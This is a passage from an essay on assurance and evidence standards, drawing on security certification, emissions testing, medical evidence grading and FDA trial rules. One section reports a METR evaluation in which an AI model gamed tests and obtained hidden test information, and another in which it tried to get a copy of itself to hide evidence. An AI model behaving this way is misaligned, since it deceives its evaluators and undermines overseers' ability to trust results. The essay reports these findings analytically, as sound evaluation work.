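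The points let a buyer compare results, but they are conventions. According to the methodology, the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies, and weaknesses that each seem hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, notes in a comparison of scoring methods that these methods do not really cover attacks with several parts. Smart-card evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from that of repeating it. This distinction is also useful for software, since one person may spend months finding a weakness that thousands can then exploit in minutes.

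At VAN.2, evaluators also aren't expected to test for weaknesses that only a more than basic attacker could exploit. If they find one, they report it as a "residual vulnerability", and the product can still pass. FMV's *Scheme note 22 vulnerability assessment*, guidance from the defence agency that runs Sweden's certification scheme, adds that evaluators need only report residual vulnerabilities one step above the level they tested. A VAN.2 certificate with no reported weaknesses is therefore no evidence that a product would withstand an expert who had a month to attack it.

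### The EU Cybersecurity Act

The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 has a simpler scale, with three assurance levels for digital products and services. The amended text now in force (European Union, 2025) specifies a type of attacker for each level, the minimum evaluation required and who may attest to the result.

| Level | Threat in view | Least evaluation | Who may vouch for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | Review of the technical documents | An accredited assessment body, or the manufacturer itself if the scheme allows it |
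| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known vulnerabilities, and tests that the security functions work | An accredited assessment body |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same checks to a higher standard, plus penetration testing by skilled attackers | The national certification authority, or an assessment body with its approval or delegation |

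Penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission, is compulsory only at the high level. The evaluator may substitute a test with equivalent effect if a penetration test would be inappropriate. In justified cases, a scheme can allow only public bodies to issue certificates at the lower levels. The level must match the risk of the intended use, measured by the probability and impact of an incident. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it.

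The Act raises its requirements for independence and adversarial testing together, so a product at the high level gets both. This makes sense for the most dangerous uses, but it leaves a gap at the middle level, where a manufacturer can obtain a "substantial" certificate under the Act's general rules without anyone having tried to break its product.

Individual schemes can close that gap. The first European Union scheme, for products evaluated under the Common Criteria, places VAN.1 and VAN.2 at the substantial level and VAN.3 to VAN.5 at the high level. Evaluators run penetration tests even at VAN.1, but they imitate only the weakest class of attacker. Someone who reads that a product "has passed penetration testing" therefore still needs to know which class of attacker the testers imitated. Under the scheme, applicants should explain their choice of level.

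Certificate holders must report vulnerabilities they discover later. The original version of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) also called for telling buyers that even a high level of certification cannot guarantee security.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (20 January 2026) would repeal the 2019 Act and replace it with a second version that includes a reformed certification framework. The provisional timetable has a committee vote in January 2027 and a vote of the full European Parliament in March (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*). In late November 2026, the member states removed a power to label a whole country a cyber threat but kept the rest of the reform, according to Clubic's *L’UE renonce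 à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber*. Until the EU adopts the new law, the 2019 Act's three levels apply.

The proposal would also let authorities consider who owns a supplier and which country's laws it must obey. De Lara argues in *Securing Europe Without Sacrificing Regulatory Certainty* that such open-ended judgments would undermine technical standards and make long-term investment riskier. But penetration testers, who can only attack the product they are given, cannot find out whether a government might later order the supplier to send out a harmful update. An agency worried about this needs another kind of evidence.

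### Volkswagen's emissions software

Even a competent and honest tester can get the wrong answer if the tested party recognises the test. American regulators measured car emissions by running cars on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected this test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software switched the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen put the worldwide figure at about 11 million.

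Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the fraud. Suppose every clean car passes a test and 5% of dirty cars pass by luck. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 20. If 1 dirty car in 10 has software that detects the test and always passes, the ratio falls to about 6.9, and the combined ratio from repeated tests can never exceed 10. A fault shared by several witnesses limits the value of their combined evidence in the same way.

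In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, which exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by factors of 15 to 35 and 5 to 20. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly met the limit. When regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the deception more than a year later, only after the regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

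The International Council on Clean Transportation, which commissioned the study, had expected to show that diesel cars could meet strict American emissions limits on the road. The researchers were not looking for cheating, and their choice of test conditions mattered more than hostile intent. This is a reason to define adversarial testing by what testers do rather than by how suspicious they are.

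Regulators have since made their tests harder to recognise. The EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests without describing them in advance, and the EU introduced emission tests on public roads in 2017. Developers evaluated under the Common Criteria methodology should likewise not learn beforehand exactly which samples the evaluator will examine. The benefits agency could have testers send invented claimants through the live system on days the vendor does not know about. If it tests only a demonstration copy prepared by the vendor, it must trust that the copy behaves like the live system, which an auditor at the highest AI Assurance Level would not do.

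### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

AI models can undermine a test without anyone programming them to. In June 2026 the non-profit METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In some runs it obtained information about the hidden tests that METR used for marking. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

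The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

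Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would make the model roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so the first figure may be too low and the last is almost certainly too high. Excluding those runs removes most of the evidence about long tasks, which explains why the middle figure has such a wide interval.

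METR set a rule for cheating in advance, and applying it gives 11.3 hours, but this was not enough to make the measurement usable because the rule was based on the assumption that cheating would be rare. Testers also have to state in advance how much cheating would make a result unusable. For the benefits software, such a rule might void the test if more than a few of the vendor's results came from cases that its staff had corrected by hand.

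METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, so the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own reporting. METR otherwise had good access, including to a version of the model without its usual safeguards and a record of the model's reasoning.

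Because the model misbehaved openly, and OpenAI detected and shared incidents of cheating and concealment, METR considers it likely that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR had already observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and the incidents OpenAI shared included the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

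One weakness of this argument is that catching clumsy misbehaviour is only weak evidence that monitoring would catch anything subtle. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only weeks later, so detecting incidents evidently did not prevent serious ones. But METR is right that a clean result can have two opposite explanations. It says that ordinary pre-release testing cannot tell them apart, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

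As in its 2025 review, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the evaluation's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Red-teaming for show

AI developers usually call adversarial testing "red-teaming". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that red-teaming exercises varied widely in their purpose, which was often vague, and in who took part, what resources they had and what happened to the findings. The paper accepts that red-teaming can be valuable, but concludes that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theatre.

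The criticism has force because any developer can hire a few people for a week and announce that its model "underwent extensive red-teaming", whether or not the model is safe. Even though the testing took place, the announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is weak evidence of safety. The developer may also have chosen the testers, ruled out the riskiest features and decided to release the model whatever the testers found. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises a similar concern about audits becoming a checkbox exercise. It recommends that auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of validating those a company has selected.

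Existing standards offer a partial remedy. Evaluators under the Common Criteria must report their approach, the configuration they tested, the depth of testing and the results. They document each planned test well enough for another evaluator to repeat it, and give the five attack-potential scores for every weakness they find. A European standard, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), sets the evaluator's skill level and the estimated work for each task in advance. A buyer can compare two products evaluated this way because both have faced similar effort. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise.

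A developer can reach 1,000 hours of testing by having testers repeat one kind of attempt, so a report of hours also needs to list which conditions the testers tried and which they didn't. This is fairly easy for a firewall with a fixed set of connections, but nobody has a satisfactory way to do it for a language model, which accepts almost any text. But detailed public reports can help attackers, or let a developer adjust its system to pass the same tests next time.

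Most of these objections concern publication, and a buyer can get around them by requiring the full report for itself and publishing a summary. For the claim that at most 1 in 100 suspensions is wrong even on bad days, the benefits agency might set this minimum:

- Two testers with experience of similar systems, whom the agency chooses and pays, work for 30 days each.
- They have the source code, a full copy of the system and permission to test the live one unannounced.
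- They find at least 16 of 20 faults that the agency has planted.
- They list every condition they tried and every one they had to leave out.
- No condition on the list pushes the error rate above 1 in 100, by a definition of "wrong" that the agency fixed before the start.

If the testers find only 5 of the planted faults, the agency should treat the claim as unresolved, even if they find no other faults.

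## Whether a higher tier is always stronger: the case of medicine

Medicine has formally ranked evidence since 1979, when the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination had to decide which routine check-ups doctors should offer. The task force put randomised controlled trials at the top of its scale. In these trials, researchers randomly assign patients to get either a treatment or a placebo or the usual care. The task force ranked them above observational studies, in which patients and doctors choose the treatment and researchers record what happens. It put the opinions of respected authorities last.

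This scale grades studies by their method, whereas the five tiers mostly grade claims by who has checked them. Both are based on the assumption that higher-level evidence is usually the better guide, and doctors have had decades to find out how often that is true.

Hormone treatment after the menopause is the best-known case for ranking randomised trials above observational studies. In observational studies, women who took hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease than women who didn't, but they also tended to be healthier to begin with. The Women's Health Initiative then assigned 16,608 women at random to combined hormones or a placebo, and reported in 2002 that the hormone group had 29% more coronary heart disease than the placebo group.

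But this was only part of the explanation. In *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (2008), Hernán and colleagues re-examined one of the largest observational studies and followed each woman from when she started treatment, as a trial does. Most of the disagreement disappeared once they also allowed for time since menopause and length of follow-up. The earlier analyses could have come much closer to the trial's result with the data they had, but they gave too little weight to the first months of treatment, when the risk was highest.

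### How GRADE works

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) keeps the ranking but lets raters overrule it. An international working group began developing it in 2000, and the World Health Organization and the Cochrane network of medical reviewers now use it. Raters grade all the studies of one outcome together, starting randomised trials at "high" and observational studies at "low".

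Raters can then lower the grade, usually by one or two levels, for each of five problems:

- **Risk of bias:** the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results, for instance by letting patients know which treatment they had.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question.
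- **Imprecision:** there are too few patients or events to pin down the effect.
- **Publication bias:** researchers or companies seem to have left unfavourable studies unpublished.

They can also raise it, mostly for observational studies, for three reasons:

- The effect is large, meaning that the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk.
- Higher doses have larger effects.
- Any remaining bias would have hidden the effect instead of producing it.

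| Final grade | What the rater believes |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different |

The working group's introduction, *GRADE guidelines* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2011), uses the example of antibiotics for children with middle-ear infections. One outcome is hearing a month later. Four randomised trials with 927 children covered it, so the evidence starts at high. The raters found no serious bias, unexplained disagreement or sign of missing trials. However, the trials measured how the eardrum responds to pressure rather than hearing itself. This is only a rough guide to how well a child hears, so the raters lowered the grade one level for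 indirectness. The estimated effect ranged from 25% fewer abnormal results to 7% more. Another rater might have lowered the grade again for this imprecision, but these raters did not, so the final grade was moderate.

The same treatment received different grades for different outcomes:

| Outcome | Per 1,000 children without antibiotics | Per 1,000 with antibiotics | Grade | Reason for lowering |
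|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain after 2–7 days | 257 | 185 | High | None |
| Abnormal eardrum test after a month | 350 | 311 | Moderate | Indirectness |
| Vomiting, diarrhoea or rash | 113 | 156 | Moderate | Inconsistency: rates ranged from 1% to 56% |

A parent can therefore be fairly sure that antibiotics spare about 72 children in 1,000 some pain, and somewhat less sure that they give 43 others a side effect. A single grade for antibiotics would hide this difference in certainty, just as a single tier for a piece of software would hide similar differences.

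The evidence on sleeping position and cot death shows how a grade can rise. Nobody could ethically assign babies at random to sleep on their fronts, so the evidence is observational and starts with a grade of low. But babies who slept on their fronts had about four times the risk, an effect large enough to raise the grade to moderate.

Since 2019, GRADE has also allowed observational studies to start with a high rating if raters use a tool that compares each study with an ideal trial, so the type of study affects the rating only through the biases it allows. Most still end up with a low rating, because raters usually find a serious risk that the groups differed from the start.

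### How well the grades perform

Raters who follow GRADE agree with one another fairly well. *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses* (Mustafa et al., 2013) compared how students and members of the GRADE working group rated 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with the full procedure. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between two working-group members rose from 0.27 by impression to 0.72 with GRADE, and agreement among students rose from 0.31 to 0.66. Some of the raters had helped to design the system, but the students agreed almost as closely.

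Raters can agree on a grade that is wrong, so a better test is whether estimates with high grades hold up as more studies arrive. *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low* (Gartlehner et al., 2016) tested this with 160 sets of evidence of varying quality, drawn from larger Cochrane reviews whose evidence had earned a high grade. Professional reviewers graded each set using an American version of GRADE. When one estimate matched the full review and another did not, the matching one had the better grade only about 56–58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. High-grade estimates held up less often than users of the grades expected, and low-grade ones more often. The test put GRADE at a disadvantage, because every set came from a topic where the evidence eventually earned a high grade, but the results still don't support treating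 the grades as probabilities.

The difference between types of study is also less clear-cut than the ranking implies. A Cochrane review by Anglemyer and colleagues, *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs compared with those assessed in randomized trials* (2014), found that observational and randomized estimates differed by only about 8% on average, which could be due to chance. The two still aren't interchangeable, because if observational studies overstate some effects by half and understate others by a similar factor, the average difference will be small, but a doctor who relies on any one study may be badly wrong.

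### Three objections to ranking by type of study

The philosopher John Worrall attacked the special status of randomised trials in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002) and later papers. His argument has four premises:

1. Supporters claim that randomisation makes the groups alike in everything except the treatment, including factors nobody has thought of.
2. Any single randomisation can leave the groups unalike by chance, and with countless factors, some imbalance is almost certain.
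3. It does not help that the groups would balance over endless repetitions, because researchers run the trial once.
4. Researchers have other ways to stop doctors from steering healthier patients towards the new treatment, such as matching patients on known factors.

He concludes that randomisation does not put a trial in a class of its own.

Premise 2 is correct, because with 20 unrelated characteristics, each with a 5% chance of a notable imbalance, the chance of at least one imbalance is 64%. But the statistician Stephen Senn replies in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (2013) that only the combined effect of all the imbalances matters, so the groups do not need to match on every factor. A randomised trial's margin of error already allows for how large that combined effect could be by chance. An observational study's margin of error does not allow for the imbalances that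 patients' choices create, because nobody knows how strongly those choices have skewed the groups.

Worrall's main example is ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies with failing lungs. Around 80% of such babies had died with ordinary treatment, while most survived on ECMO, so he argued that the evidence was already strong enough without a randomised trial. In a British trial reported in 1996, 54 of 92 babies (59%) died with ordinary treatment, compared with 30 of 93 (32%) on ECMO. ECMO does save lives, as the earlier comparison indicated, but it seems to save fewer than that comparison implied.

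Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher, accepts that a well-run trial can establish that a treatment worked for the people in it. But she argues, in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007) and later work with Jeremy Hardie, that to infer the treatment will work somewhere else, people also need to know that it operates in the same way there and that whatever helped it succeed in the trial is present. The trial provides no evidence for either premise. Since a conclusion is no more secure than its weakest premise, the conclusion that the treatment will work elsewhere may be little better than a guess, even after a perfect trial.

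Cartwright and Hardie use the example of class size. A large randomised trial in Tennessee in the 1980s found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, but it lacked enough qualified teachers and classrooms, and evaluators found little clear benefit. One reply is that raters can lower a grade for indirectness. Another is that observational studies have the same limitation, so the objection gives no reason to rank them above trials. Both replies are fair, but a rater can lower the grade only after realising that qualified teachers mattered. That knowledge often comes from local people, whose opinions rank last in the hierarchies.

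In *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014), Jacob Stegenga objects to any single ranking of evidence. He argues that the quality of evidence depends on many features, such as randomisation, size, blinding, analysis and relevance to the patient, while a hierarchy ranks studies by only one or a few. Since no feature always outweighs the others, a hierarchy will sometimes rank worse evidence higher, as it can when it places a small, careless trial above a large, careful observational study.

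Defenders can reply that GRADE covers most of these features, but raters still have to combine them, and reasonable people do this differently. Jüni and colleagues (1999), in *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis*, applied 25 quality scales to the same 17 trials, which compared a newer type of heparin with the standard one for preventing blood clots after surgery. The newer drug was better only in the low-quality trials according to six of the scales, and only in the high-quality trials according to seven others.

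A crude ranking still has one advantage over case-by-case judgement, because people can set it in advance. A company free to weigh the evidence as it likes can always find a reason to give its favourable study the most weight. The three objections are decisive against a ranking that nobody may overrule, but much weaker against a default order that a rater can depart from by giving a reason, which is the most that the five tiers can offer.

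### One trial or two

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets a minimum standard of evidence that a drug works. A 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and for decades the FDA generally took the plural to mean at least two. In practice, a company needed two pivotal trials (the main trials that support an application), each with a statistically significant result.

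*Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (Held, 2023) gives the usual calculation of how often a drug with no effect would pass two trials. Each trial has a one-sided significance threshold of 2.5%, so the drug passes a single trial 1 time in 40. If the trials are independent, it passes both 1 time in 1,600 (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625).

Since 1997, the law has also let the FDA accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". In February 2026, Martin Makary, the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for biological products, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that this would become the default (Prasad and Makary, 2026). They accepted that requiring a second trial cuts false positives from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, but argued that a second trial mattered most when companies tested substances they barely understood. They said companies now know much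 more about how a drug works before they test it, and can check whether it changes what it should in the body.

They added that two trials with poor comparison groups or badly chosen outcomes give false assurance, and that reviewers could examine a single trial more closely. They cite estimates that a pivotal trial costs $30–150 million. They would still ask for two trials if the drug's mechanism was vague, the outcome was short-term or indirect, or the single trial had a deficiency.

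How much a second trial adds depends on how many of the drugs that companies test actually work. Suppose they test 1,000 drugs, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time:

| Drugs that work | Rule | Working drugs that pass | Ineffective drugs that pass | Ineffective share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | One trial | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 of 1,000 | Two trials | 405 | 0.3 | 0.08% |
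| 100 of 1,000 | One trial | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 of 1,000 | Two trials | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

If half of the drugs work, the second trial keeps out about 12 ineffective drugs but also rejects 45 that work. If only 1 in 10 works, it keeps out 22 ineffective drugs and rejects 9 that work. The officials' case is therefore much better for drugs with a well-understood mechanism, which are more likely to work. Lega, Provencher and colleagues, in *Redefining Regulatory Proof*, object that the officials' statistics leave out the probability that a drug works before it is tested and the trial's chance of detecting a real effect (its power). They also see replication as a safeguard in its own right, because it tests whether a result holds under other conditions.

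Other critics objected to how the FDA made the change. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, who asked whether the officials had consulted anyone and what data they had used. Richard Pazdur, the head of the FDA's drug centre, had left in 2025, citing the policy as one of his reasons. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School told STAT that the change would only "ratchet down" expectations of high-quality trials, while Makary said the FDA was not lowering any standards.

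The change was smaller than the announcement suggested. Former commissioner Robert Califf told Al-Faruque that over half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supportive evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one had been the most common number of supporting studies since 2017. It is less certain whether the requirement for supportive evidence has any effect. Cazzola, Stolz and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal to Certainty*, cite an analysis of 185 single-trial approvals from 2015 to 2023, only 19.5% of which referred to supporting evidence. Reviewers may have had such evidence without mentioning it, but if they had none, the real minimum for most of these drugs was one trial.

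### The revised draft guidance

Makary and Prasad have since left the FDA, but the policy survives in FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft from June that the agency opened to comments until 22 September. It describes two ways to get approval with a single trial:

- **An adequate trial plus strong confirmatory evidence**, generally from other well-controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs.
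- **A "highly persuasive" trial plus early-phase evidence.** The trial should have a meaningful outcome such as survival, consistent results across outcomes and groups of patients, little missing data, and enough American patients if it is international.

The FDA also recognises that the threshold should depend on how likely the drug seemed to work before the trial. If it seemed unlikely to work, 2.5% may be too lax, and for a serious disease without good treatments the agency may accept a weaker threshold. The draft gives no figures, but going by the table above, if only 1 drug in 10 works, the threshold would have to be about 1 in 360 to keep the share of ineffective drugs among those that pass at 2.7%, the same as when half of the drugs work.

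According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft requires confirmatory evidence strong enough to take the place of a second trial. That is a high bar, because passing a trial with 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 36 (0.90 ÷ 0.025). Encouraging early results would have a ratio of only 2 if 80% of effective drugs and 40% of ineffective ones produced them.

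Early-phase evidence can also be counted twice. Suppose good early results persuade the FDA that a drug will probably work, so it accepts the usual threshold for the trial. If it then accepts the same results as confirmation, it has counted them both before and after the trial.

A single trial also leaves Cartwright's question open. BioSpace's *Ivonescimab’s changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design* reports that the FDA rejected a lung cancer drug partly because the agency doubted that the results applied to American patients. The trial's main comparison measured how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse, and 93% of the events in that comparison had occurred in China. The agency's other reasons included the lack of a statistically significant survival benefit.

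### What one stricter trial can replace

A single large trial would give the same protection against chance as two smaller ones if the FDA set its threshold at 1 in 1,600 instead of 1 in 40. With the same total number of patients, the large trial would detect a working drug about 91% of the time, compared with 81% for the pair. Requiring two successes wastes some information, because a drug fails if it does extremely well in one trial and narrowly misses in the other.

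A stricter threshold does not protect against a flaw in the design. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a flaw makes a useless drug look effective, for instance because side effects reveal to patients that they have the real drug. Suppose also that the flaw affects both or neither of two trials with the same design, but that flaws in trials with different designs are unrelated.

| Evidence | Ineffective drugs that pass if the design is sound | With a 2% chance of a flaw in each design |
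|---|---|---|
| One trial at 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 22 |
| One trial at 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 49 |
| Two trials with the same design | 1 in 1,600 | About 1 in 49 |
| Two trials with different designs | 1 in 1,600 | About 1 in 500 |

Two identical trials therefore offer hardly more protection against this kind of fault than one strict trial. FDA likewise says in its draft that two positive trials may be more persuasive if they are not identical. This supports the officials' claim that counting trials is a poor measure of evidence, but it also supports their critics, because testing a treatment under two designs takes more than one trial.

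Even trials with similar designs can produce conflicting results. Cazzola and colleagues describe two parallel trials of itepekimab, a drug for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). In one, patients on the drug had 27% fewer flare-ups than those on a placebo. The other found no significant effect. If the company had run only the successful trial, nobody would have known that a similar trial could fail to show a benefit.

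The failed trial did not prove that the drug is useless. If each trial had 80% power, the likelihood ratio is 32 for a success, about 0.2 for a failure, and 6.6 for the two together. Cazzola and colleagues estimated that a COPD drug has a 16% chance of reaching the market. If we take that as a rough starting probability that the drug works, the success raises it to 86% and the failure then lowers it to 56%. A regulator that saw only the successful trial would be far too confident that the drug works.

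Held examines ways to combine two trials without requiring each to pass separately. Pooling them is risky because one very strong result can outweigh a second trial that found nothing. Held prefers a method from the statistician Eugene Edgington, which adds the two p-values (the probability of a result at least as good if the drug does nothing) and requires a total of at most 0.035. Neither p-value can exceed 0.035, which limits how much a strong trial can make up for a weak one. Results of 0.001 and 0.030 would pass, although the second misses the usual threshold, while two results of 0.024 would fail, although both meet it. The overall false-positive rate stays at 1 in 1,600, and in simulations the method approved 3 to 5 percentage points more working drugs than the two-trials rule.

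Both sides of the debate often rely on post-approval studies to correct mistakes, but these can come late or not at all. By 2015, companies had finished only 54% of the 614 studies that the FDA requested from them in 2009 and 2010 (Cazzola et al.). Some studies do correct an error. For example, a drug for the nerve disease ALS received approval in 2022, and its maker withdrew it in 2024 after a larger trial found no benefit.

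### An independent score on a faulty test

When several laboratories run the same flawed AI test, their results have the same problem as those of the two identical drug trials. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real bug reports. A model writes a fix for each, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI helped create the set in 2024 by having software developers screen the problems, hence the name "Verified".

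In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

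The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the rate among the other 362 is probably lower. Bad tests lower a capable model's score and memorised answers raise any model's score, so an outsider who sees only the total cannot separate the two effects.

An independent laboratory that reruns the benchmark can confirm that a developer did not invent its score, but the benchmark's faults affect the laboratory's result just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of models that are good at fixing unfamiliar bugs reach a certain score, and only 10% of weak models do. Reaching that score then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If memorised answers let 50% of weak models reach it, the ratio drops to 1.2, whoever runs the test. The developer's own results on new, carefully checked problems could easily be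 better evidence, even though they belong to a lower tier.

OpenAI's audit is self-attested. The company was admitting a fault in its own work, but a developer can gain by retiring a benchmark on which its rivals do well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. This supports the finding, though less strongly if Epoch relied on OpenAI's audit.

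### Separate rankings for internal and external validity

*The Gold in Bias* proposes two hierarchies for evidence about AI systems, one for internal validity and one for external validity. Internal validity is the extent to which a model's behaviour comes from its intended design rather than something else, such as a quirk of the data. External validity is the extent to which its performance carries over to other people and settings. The paper links 16 verification methods to the biases they can detect and the kind of validity they support.

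GRADE raters lower a single grade both for bias, which concerns internal validity, and for indirectness, which concerns external validity. A "moderate" grade could therefore mean that a study was flawed, or that it was sound but its patients differed from those the decision affects. The first problem calls for a better study, and the second for a study of the relevant patients. GRADE's notes give the reason for the grade, but it often gets lost when someone quotes only the grade.

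| Evidence about the benefits software | Internal validity | External validity for this agency |
|---|---|---|
| An audit office reinvestigates a random sample of suspensions in another region | Strong | Uncertain, because claimants and records may differ |
| The agency counts successful appeals among its own claimants | Weak, because many people who wrongly lose money never appeal | Strong |
| An outside laboratory reruns the vendor's test, whose answers the software saw during development | Weak | Weak |
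| An audit office reinvestigates a random sample of the agency's own suspensions | Strong | Strong for the period it covers |

The outside laboratory's result comes from an independent party, but it would be the worst basis for a decision. An agency that used only the five tiers might accept it.

Two rankings are harder to use than one, because the agency has to make a single decision. The agency can set a separate minimum for each, so that an excellent audit of the wrong region doesn't make up for knowing almost nothing about its own claimants. Two rankings also don't remove Stegenga's objection, since each kind of validity still depends on several features. *The Gold in Bias* builds its hierarchies from earlier research and 30 examples of bias, which leaves open whether their levels predict a system's performance any better than GRADE's grades predicted later findings.

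## Setting the minimum by the cost of error

The FDA may accept weaker evidence for a drug against a serious disease that has no good treatment, because refusing a drug that works would do great harm. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". The benefits agency risks both errors. If it accepts the vendor's 1-in-100 claim and the claim is false, the software will stop payments to too many people who are entitled to them. If it refuses a true claim, it will keep losing money to fraud that the software would have caught.

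### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that nobody can decide how much evidence is enough without a view on how bad a mistake would be. His argument has four premises:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
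4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, in ethical terms, a mistake would be.

Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments while doing science, not only when they choose what to study. For example, people should demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

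Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Whether this is probable enough depends on how the vaccine will be used, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. A doctor might want to give it to a child, and a vet might want to give it to a pet monkey. A single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis cannot suit both, and the strictest standard would be wrong for every less serious use. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

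Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, so the scientist still has to make a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that physics textbooks list their laws without attaching probabilities to them.

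Later philosophers have defended both sides. Isaac Levi argued that a scientist can accept a hypothesis as true, by standards that scientists share, without judging it safe to act on. Audi (1982) examines this criticism in detail in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, allows values to influence how much evidence is enough but not to count as evidence themselves. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. The five tiers illustrate her point, because an auditor whose check falls between two tiers has to round up or down, and the better choice depends on which mistake would be worse.

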